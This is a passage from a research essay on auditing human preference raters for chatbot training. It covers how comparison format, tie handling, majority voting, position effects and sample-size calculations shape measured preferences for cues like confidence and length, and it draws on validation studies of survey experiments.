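Only new answer options made a clear difference in both tasks. Some of the other apparent effects may be false positives, since about one in 18 such tests should be significant by chance. The tests also treated the texts as independent, but each person labelled 20 of them, so one unusual person could affect many texts. The results give an auditor more reason to copy the developer's answer options than the exact phrasing, but nobody in this experiment chose between two responses.

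### Looking for errors first

Hosking and colleagues asked two groups of raters to score each answer's overall quality, and had one group check the answer for errors first. For almost every kind of error, that group's scores correlated more strongly with the errors marked than the other group's did. The researchers concluded that checking for particular errors primes raters to give those errors more weight.

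Another explanation is that the error group supplied both the error marks and its own scores. A member who wrongly believed that an answer contained a false claim would mark an error and also lower her score. The quality group's scores came from different people, who didn't share her mistake, so the correlation would be higher in the error group even without priming.

The two groups' average scores differed very little, by at most 0.13 on the five-point scale for each model and for the human-written reference answers. These averages could hide a larger penalty for the few answers that contained errors. A better test would compare both groups' scores against errors that a third group had marked.

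Even without priming, marking errors and giving an overall score measure different things. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality group's scores, and found that refusing to answer had the largest effect and factual errors a much smaller one. An assertive tone roughly halved the share of answers in which raters marked a factual error. But if raters give factual errors little weight overall, missing some of them will not change many preferences. An auditor who wants to predict preferences should therefore measure them directly.

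Asking raters whether an answer sounds confident doesn't show whether they reward confidence. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people agreed on which of two responses was more direct and which was more qualified, but five preferred the direct one and two preferred the qualified one.

### Side by side or one at a time

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied how judgments change when people see options together or separately. In his best-known example, people said what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

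Confidence in the tomato answer is probably more like the number of entries. Few raters would notice a missing "probably" in an answer they read alone, but they could easily spot the omission beside the hedged version. Headings and bullet points are visible either way. Replacing separate scores with side-by-side comparison might therefore increase the effect of confidence more than the effect of formatting.

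Bansal and colleagues provide the closest human evidence on chatbot responses. They took 500 natural pairs and had 13 Mechanical Turk workers score the responses individually from 1 to 7. Another 13 workers saw the responses in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". The researchers combined three workers' judgments in each format, then compared the results:

| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
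|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same winner, or both gave a tie | 40.6% |
| One format gave a winner and the other gave a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

They report that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. Most of those disagreements involve a tie, however, and raters also disagree when the format stays the same. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the combined choices of three others, agreement was 62.7%, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, agreement between the two formats is

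$$40.6\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 45.0\% = 63.1\%$$

So changing the format produced about as much disagreement as adding another rater. Format probably still has some effect, because two combined judgments should agree with each other more often than a combined judgment agrees with a single worker's. But the 60% figure greatly overstates that effect.

In the study's third format, workers saw both responses together and scored each one. These scores disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses at once, but ordinary disagreement between raters could also explain much of this figure.

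The paper's examples don't establish which qualities count for more when raters compare responses than when they score them one at a time. According to the abstract, people scored denser responses higher but preferred accurate ones in pairs. But in an example in the main text, people chose the denser response in the pair and gave it a lower score when they rated it alone. Length made no clear difference in either format, though the responses averaged only about 50 words, which left little room for padding.

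The effect of format is much clearer for AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that an AI judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic. These edits reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judges compared responses directly, but only 9% when the judges scored each response separately. When two responses were designed to be equally good, the judges gave them identical scores in 85–93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Direct comparison seems to push these judges to find a difference and act on it. The study had no placebo edits, so some of the reversals could come from the rewriting itself.

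In Huang and colleagues' study of AI judges of edited images, cue effects also differed between scores and pairwise choices.

### Ties and majority votes

An audit's result also depends on what happens to raters who have no preference. Suppose that 38% of raters prefer the confident tomato answer, 22% prefer the hedged one and 40% see no difference. The isolated effect could then take several values:

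| Treatment of undecided raters | Share for the confident answer | Isolated effect |
|---|---|---|
| They declare a tie, which counts as half a win | 58% | 8 points |
| They declare a tie, and the auditor drops it | 63% | 13 points |
| They must choose, and pick at random | 58% | 8 points |
| They must choose, and three in four pick the confident answer | 68% | 18 points |

In the last row, raters use confidence as a tie-breaker. This would matter most in edited pairs, where the answers differ in little else, but ties can be common in natural pairs too. In Bansal and colleagues' ranking group, the combined choice was "equal" for 31% of pairs.

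Majority voting can enlarge an effect as well. After setting aside ties and split votes, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave each pair to the version that most of its three raters chose. If two out of three people prefer a list, the list gets the whole win. The researchers also report how often individual votes agreed with the majority, which makes it possible to estimate the individual vote share. Let $m$ be the share of pairs that the version with the cue wins, and $a$ the average share of votes that agree with the majority. If agreement is similar whichever version wins, and voters in the minority chose the other version, the cue's share of individual votes is

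$$v = ma + (1-m)(1-a)$$

| Cue | Pairs won by majority vote | Agreement with the majority | Estimated share of individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | 80.7% | 74% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 77.3% | 34% |
| Length | 33.7% | 71.9% | 43% |

The preference for lists remains strong, but the dislike of long answers shrinks from 16 points to 7. A developer who collects one vote per pair should compare its data with the last column.

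### Reasons, time and position

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for detailed justifications and warned that "submissions lacking sufficient detail or care cannot be accepted". A rater who expects to defend her choice may read more carefully, but she may also favour whichever response is easiest to defend, such as a list she can describe as easier to read. The only direct evidence here is from Li and colleagues. In their study, asking for an explanation raised the median time for a survey from 7–8 minutes to about 16 without clearly changing the emotion labels.

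Written reasons are also poor evidence of why someone made a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 Prolific members chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 9% of these swaps.

One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after a swap, praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some participants may have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. But many explanations drew on the response the participant had rejected. So an auditor can't rule out an effect of confidence just because nobody mentions it.

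A response's position can also affect raters' choices without their noticing. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. Randomising the order keeps position from favouring either tomato answer, but it doesn't stop position from deciding some of the choices. If a quarter of raters took the answer on the right regardless of content, an 8-point effect among the others would appear as 6 points overall. This could be a larger problem for edited pairs than for natural ones, because edited answers are nearly identical, as the stockings were.

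Time and pay differ widely between audits. The quality group of Hosking and colleagues earned £0.30 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 90 seconds. Raters for Bharadwaj and colleagues earned $1.00 per pair at about $15 an hour, which implies about four minutes per pair. Neither team varied time or pay at random, and the direction of any effect is hard to guess. A hurried rater might rely on tone because she has no time to check facts, or might read too quickly to notice the tone.

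### Conversations that the rater began

Bharadwaj and colleagues used only single questions and replies, and they acknowledge that longer conversations might give different results, particularly for sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, sycophancy raised ratings by the same amount in live chats as in single replies.

Participants in both of those experiments saw only one kind of reply, to a problem they had or imagined having. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who showed no clear preference for flattery, compared two replies to someone else's question. Whose question it is, or whether raters can see a less flattering reply, may therefore matter more than the number of turns. Chatbot Arena users ask their own questions and compare two answers. Neither team tested that combination, so neither result transfers directly to Arena votes.

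### Which features does an audit need to match?

An audit only has to copy the features of the developer's task that change the cue's effect. This is a good defence of simple audits if the auditor knows which features those are.

The task features most likely to affect the results are whether raters see the versions side by side, how the audit handles ties and majority votes, and whether the instructions draw attention to the cue. The argument about ties and majority votes is mostly arithmetic. The evidence on side-by-side display comes largely from AI judges, and an effect from instructions that name a cue is plausible but untested. There is little evidence that minor rewording matters, or that a live conversation changes how much people reward flattery in their ratings. However, few experiments have measured the same cue with human raters under two versions of a task, so other features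 may matter that nobody has tested.

Edited pairs may also be unusually sensitive to the task. Bansal and colleagues found that when their formats gave opposite winners, the two responses' separate scores tended to be closer together. The two tomato answers are about as close as different answers can be. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled opinion and construct one from the context when asked. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that unstable answers can change the results, but not that the task made them unstable. If their argument is right, a feature of the task that barely affects natural pairs could still distort an audit that uses edited pairs.

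The task a developer gives raters may also change after the audit. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and redesigning interfaces so that people state preferences the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Its experiments used sequential decisions instead of chatbot answers, but a developer that adopted a similar approach would have to repeat its audits with the new training and interface.

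## How can an audit be checked against real preference collection?

The most direct way to check an audit is to compare its results with choices that people made in the real setting. No published audit of preference raters seems to include this check, but political scientists have tested similar experiments this way, and the best precedent comes from Switzerland.

### Citizenship votes in Switzerland

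Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet that briefly described each applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and integration, and then accepted or rejected the applicant by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015) compared those votes with a survey about invented applicants. In 2014, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto recruited a random sample of 1,979 voting-age Swiss citizens from the same municipalities for the survey. Their main analysis kept only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

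Each respondent worked through ten screens in one of five formats. Some formats described applicants in a paragraph, called a vignette, and others listed their attributes in a table, as conjoint experiments usually do. In four formats, respondents saw one or two applicants per screen and accepted or rejected each. In the fifth, they saw two applicants, each described in a table, and had to choose one. The researchers later gave this forced-choice format to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

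Hainmueller and colleagues estimated 21 attribute effects in each format, such as the effect of high instead of low education, and compared them with the same effects in the real votes:

| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with real rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Two tables, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Two paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
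| One table | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| One paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Two tables, forced choice, students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

For the last column, the researchers used each format's results to predict how often voters would reject the real applicants. A correlation of 0.44 is a good result, because even a regression on the real votes reached only 0.58.

In the votes, coming from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia instead of the Netherlands had raised an applicant's rejection rate by 15 to 19 percentage points, far more than anything else on the leaflet. The format with two tables also reproduced this penalty almost exactly.

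The average error makes the weaker formats look more accurate than they are. Most of the real effects were close to zero, so even a survey that found no effects at all would have been close on most of them. The single-paragraph format was off by only 4 points on average, yet none of its estimates for country of origin differed clearly from zero.

The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflet. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect it failed because respondents weren't trying very hard. In that format, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw two tables. People who saw two applicants at once also spent about 60% more time on the task, without complaining more about its length. Someone who accepts everyone contributes nothing to the estimated effect of any attribute, so this difference alone would shrink the effects by about a third. The origin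 penalty seems to have shrunk by more than that, so there may be another cause.

An audit can look like real preference collection and still give misleading results, for example if an auditor copies a developer's rating screen exactly but her raters read less carefully than the developer's do.

The choice of participants can matter a lot. The students and staff used the same forced-choice format as one group in the main sample, but their answers showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and differed from one of the real effects by 28 points.

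The survey also predicted voters' overall strictness poorly. The two-table format predicted that they would reject 21% of applicants, but they had rejected 37%. This matters less for an audit, which tries to measure the effect of a cue.

### Checks that failed

A later German study found the opposite pattern: its survey got the overall rate roughly right but the effects wrong. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to companies advertising apprenticeships and recorded which applicants were invited to an interview or test. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, without revealing that the earlier application had been fake. The 480 employers who completed the survey each judged eight applicants.

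| | Real vacancies | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average invitation rate | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish instead of a German name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of having dropped out of college instead of never having gone | +2.8 points | −5.0 points |

The +2.8 is not statistically significant, but both gaps between the real and survey effects are. Employers may have hidden their ethnic bias in the survey, but that wouldn't explain the result for dropouts, a much less sensitive subject. The survey matched the real effects no better among employers who took longer over it or showed little tendency to give socially desirable answers. Only 16% of the employers responded, but restricting the real applications to those employers didn't improve the match either.

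Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 people in rural China about land disputes. People with real disputes were less likely to have petitioned the government or gone to court than people imagining a dispute were to say they would. The two sets of answers also led to different conclusions about the effects of political connections and legal knowledge.

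The real-world benchmark can be misleading too. Incerti (2020), in *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, combined experiments that told voters about a politician's corruption. This information reduced the politician's vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but had no effect in field experiments. Incerti thinks the survey experiments overstate the effect, but that the field experiments may understate it, partly because their treatments were weak.

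Möller and Petzold's *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* reviewed 16 validation studies and found that surveys often identified what drives a decision when the real decision demanded little of people or social norms about it were weak. Surveys did badly on topics such as hiring discrimination, where the norms are strong and the decision demands a lot. This is fairly encouraging for audits. A rater who picks the confident tomato answer breaks no norm, and the choice demands as little of her in her ordinary work as it does in an audit. Flattery may be harder to study, since people may not want to admit that they like it.

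Attention is a more serious concern. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, model a choice as a weighted sum of the attributes that a person considers:

$$V = \sum_k \alpha_k u_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

Here $u_k$ is how much the person likes attribute $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is that attribute's weight. Because the weights add up to 1, an attribute gains weight when there are fewer others to consider. If the weights are equal, each attribute gets a quarter when there are four and half when there are two. Fu and Li argue that experiments can therefore exaggerate effects. Changes in what stands out can also reverse an effect or alter which attribute matters most. They think the Swiss survey worked largely because it showed respondents the same attributes voters had seen.

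Edited pairs carry a similar risk, since a cue may stand out more when little else differs between the responses.

### Does preference data offer a benchmark?

The Swiss referendums could serve as a benchmark because the researchers knew what voters had read about each applicant, and a handful of attributes captured nearly all of it. The researchers could include all of these attributes in one regression, so a factor they had left out was unlikely to be driving the votes.

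A developer's log meets the first condition, because it contains the prompt and both responses exactly as the rater saw them, but it doesn't meet the second. No short list of attributes captures everything in a page of prose, so a regression on ordinary choices can always leave out something that matters.

Published estimates for length show how uncertain such a benchmark can be. *SciArena* (2025), which analyses researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, reports a length coefficient of 0.141 and compares it with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena, a similar site for AI search tools. If these are effects per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 54%, 56% and 58% of the time, respectively.

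Even the direction of the effect can depend on what the regression controls for. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons, controlling for each answer's citations and unique content. With those controls, an answer one standard deviation longer won 1.2 percentage points less often, though this was not statistically significant. Answers with more citations also did worse once the analysis controlled for how varied the sources were, whereas Search Arena's users tended to favour answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (2025) describes its own analysis as purely correlational and calls for controlled causal studies.

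Whether an auditor's result matches could therefore depend on which of these coefficients she compares it with. An experiment inside the real process would provide a better benchmark, like the one in which Forster and Neugebauer sent invented applications to real employers.

### An audit inside the rating queue

Suppose a developer lets the tomato researcher add comparisons to its raters' daily queue. Before she starts, she should write down her predictions and what would count as success. Fu and Li distinguish three standards: getting an effect's size, its direction, or the order of importance right. A developer who wants to know which cue to deal with first needs only the order, but one who plans to subtract the effect of confidence from a reward model's scores needs the size.

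An auditor first draws a random sample of prompts from the preference-collection log, each with its two original responses, so that the result doesn't depend on hand-picked questions or an unusual style of answer. She sets some of these pairs aside for a later test. From each remaining pair, she picks one response at random and makes a confident version and a hedged version of it. She also makes placebo edits, which change the wording but not the confidence, to separate the effects of the two.

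She then adds two kinds of comparison to the queue. The first compares the confident version with the hedged version, as in an ordinary audit. The second compares one of those versions with the other response from the original pair, which I'll call the rival. The developer's usual raters judge all of these with their usual instructions, screen and pay. If the result differs from that of an earlier crowdworker audit of the same materials, she will know that the raters or the task made a difference.

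Mixing the edited pairs with natural ones makes it harder for raters to work out what the researcher is studying. Forster and Neugebauer applied only once to each company, partly to avoid detection, and the researcher could similarly limit edited pairs to about one in twenty. Two nearly identical answers will still look odd, so only the comparisons with rival answers can look like ordinary work. Raters should be told in general terms that the queue contains tests, and the developer should keep the test judgments out of its training data.

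The researcher should also vary other cues that might change the effect of confidence, such as citations and lists, in the combinations and proportions found in the log. Her average will then be the population-weighted effect, without giving rare combinations too much weight. But rare cues provide little evidence. If only 10% of responses have citations, measuring the effect of citations with the same precision takes 2.8 times as many judgments as an even split would. She can include extra examples of rare combinations and give them less weight in the average.

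A few pairs should appear twice, with the response order reversed the second time. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* repeated eight well-known conjoint studies and found substantial measurement error, which biases the estimated effects. If raters contradict themselves more often in the queue than in an earlier audit, noise could explain why the effect looks smaller in the queue.

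After raters finish their batch, the auditor can ask some of them which responses were edited and what changed. A large effect is more believable if few of them can tell.

If the developer collects feedback from the chatbot's own users, participants' choices should have consequences. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked people who had just used a chatbot whether they wanted the same one for a future conversation, and for a randomly selected 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect. Participants didn't know that the researchers had varied how sycophantic the chatbot was.

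### Comparing predictions with choices

The first test uses the comparisons with rivals. Suppose raters choose the confident version over the hedged one 58% of the time. If natural pairs have a quality gap of 2 log-odds, as in the earlier dilution example, the scoring rule predicts that making a response confident will raise its win rate against its rival by an average of only 3.4 percentage points.

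If the observed gain is much smaller than 3.4 points, raters probably give confidence less weight when the responses also differ in other ways, or the scoring rule is wrong. Different raters or instructions can't explain the shortfall, because both kinds of comparison came from the same queue.

In the second test, she uses the effects from her audit to predict the raters' choices on the natural pairs she set aside, as the Swiss researchers did with real applicants. Confidence alone will predict very little, so she needs estimates for several cues. She can then compare her predictions with those of a regression fitted to other natural pairs, as Hainmueller and colleagues compared 0.44 with 0.58.

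Her predictions may be less accurate than the regression's even if the audit is right, because the regression also captures the effects of features that tend to accompany confidence, such as specific detail. This is the most likely explanation if she passes the test with rivals but does badly on the natural pairs.

### How many judgments this takes

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a test at the 5% significance level. To tell a win rate of $p$ from 50%, the number of independent judgments required is approximately

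$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a win rate of 60%, the formula gives 194 judgments.

Telling two win rates apart requires many more. If the rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number required for each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

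Suppose the confident version wins 60% of the time when neither version has citations and 55% when both do. Detecting that difference takes about 1,530 judgments in each context, or 3,060 in total. The table applies the two formulas to examples from this and earlier sections:

| Question | Win rates | Independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Do raters prefer the confident version? | 60% against 50% | 194 |
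| The same question in the tomato audit | 58% against 50% | 304 |
| Does the confident edit do better than a placebo edit? | 58% against 53% | About 1,550 for each |
| Do citations greatly reduce the effect of confidence? | 69% against 55% | 185 in each context |
| Do citations halve the effect of confidence? | 60% against 55% | About 1,530 in each context |
| Does confidence help against a rival? | 53.4% against 50% | About 3,400 for each version |

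The total of 3,060 is almost 16 times 194, and a blog post titled *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. The difference between two effects has twice the standard error of a single effect measured on all the data. If the difference is also half as large as the effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of four takes 16 times the sample. The post adds that the factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. If an effect exists in one group and is absent in the other, the required sample is no larger than for the average effect.

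In the citation example with win rates of 69% and 55%, the effect falls by about three quarters, and detecting the interaction takes only about seven times the 52 judgments needed to detect the 69% win rate. The statistics blog Data Colada gives a similar figure, with an example in which a study has to grow from 100 people to 800 to show that a second factor reduces an effect by 70%.

An auditor who splits her 194 judgments between answers with and without citations has about a 10% chance of detecting that citations halve the effect. Even a significant result would be misleading, because in the blog post's simulation, the estimates that reach significance at 10% power are on average more than three times too large.

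The researcher can reduce the largest sample size in the table by matching rivals. If she tests the confident and hedged versions against the same rivals and compares their results rival by rival, differences in the rivals' quality no longer add noise. With the quality gaps assumed here, she needs about 1,450 judgments for each version instead of 3,400.

The confident pairs from the two citation contexts can also serve as the comparison for the placebo. The protocol then takes roughly 7,500 judgments, with about 3,060 for the two contexts, 1,550 for the placebo and 2,900 for the rivals. The repeated pairs and the questions about detection would add a little more.

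### Judgments that are not independent

These numbers assume that every judgment is independent, but judgments by the same rater, or about the same prompt, tend to resemble each other. A common correction multiplies the required sample by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of judgments per rater, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. If each rater makes 20 judgments and the correlation is only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the required number of judgments rises from 194 to 378. The same formula applies to judgments about the same prompt. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of AI judges, 8,387 scores covered 63 items. The correlation within items was 0.066, so the scores held about as much information as 870 independent ones.

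*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much dependence between people's judgments can widen a confidence interval. Seven students compared 20 pairs of short stories and chose GPT-5's story over GPT-4o's in 60% of their 140 judgments. If the judgments had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 52% to 68%. A model that allowed for differences between students and between pairs gave 43% to 78%, about what 30 independent judgments would give. Across all the study's comparisons, one student preferred the reasoning models' stories 80% of the time and another only 37%.

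More judgments from the same few raters can't remove the uncertainty caused by differences between raters. Suppose raters differ in how often they prefer confident answers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With seven raters, the margin of error can't fall below 7.4 points, however many pairs each of them judges. With 50 raters, the limit is 2.8 points. The same reasoning applies to prompts, so 200 prompts with one judgment each are better than 20 prompts with ten each.

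When comparing contexts, the researcher can limit the problem by giving every rater some pairs with citations and some without. A rater's general liking for confidence then affects both win rates equally and cancels out in the difference between them.

If clustering doubles the size of the protocol, the check will need about 15,000 judgments. At the $1.00 per pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, these would cost about $15,000, and trained contractors would cost more. Community Alignment contains over 233,000 comparisons, so the check would be about 6% as large as that dataset.

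### A cheap audit as a screen

Most developers would find it excessive to do all this for every cue, but a small audit of edited pairs can still be a useful first step. An auditor could test ten cues with 194 judgments each for less than it costs to compare one cue in two contexts. If edited pairs draw raters' attention to the cue, the larger effect is easier to detect. Fu and Li make the same point about exaggerated effects in survey experiments.

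The screen will produce both false positives and false negatives. If ten cues have no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. With 194 judgments, the audit has only about a 28% chance of detecting a cue that wins 55% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 780 judgments. Missing such a small preference matters because tuning can exploit it thousands of times.

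A larger screen would still miss a cue that helps in some contexts and hurts in others, as adapting to the user may have done in Sun and Wang's experiment. It can also get the direction of a cue's effect wrong for a developer's purposes, as it might have for length, where edited pairs and Chatbot Arena votes gave opposite results. An auditor can reduce these risks at almost no extra cost by sampling the prompts and responses from the developer's log, even for the small audit. She should also be slower to dismiss a cue if she has reason to expect its effect to vary, or if ordinary data suggests a strong preference for it.
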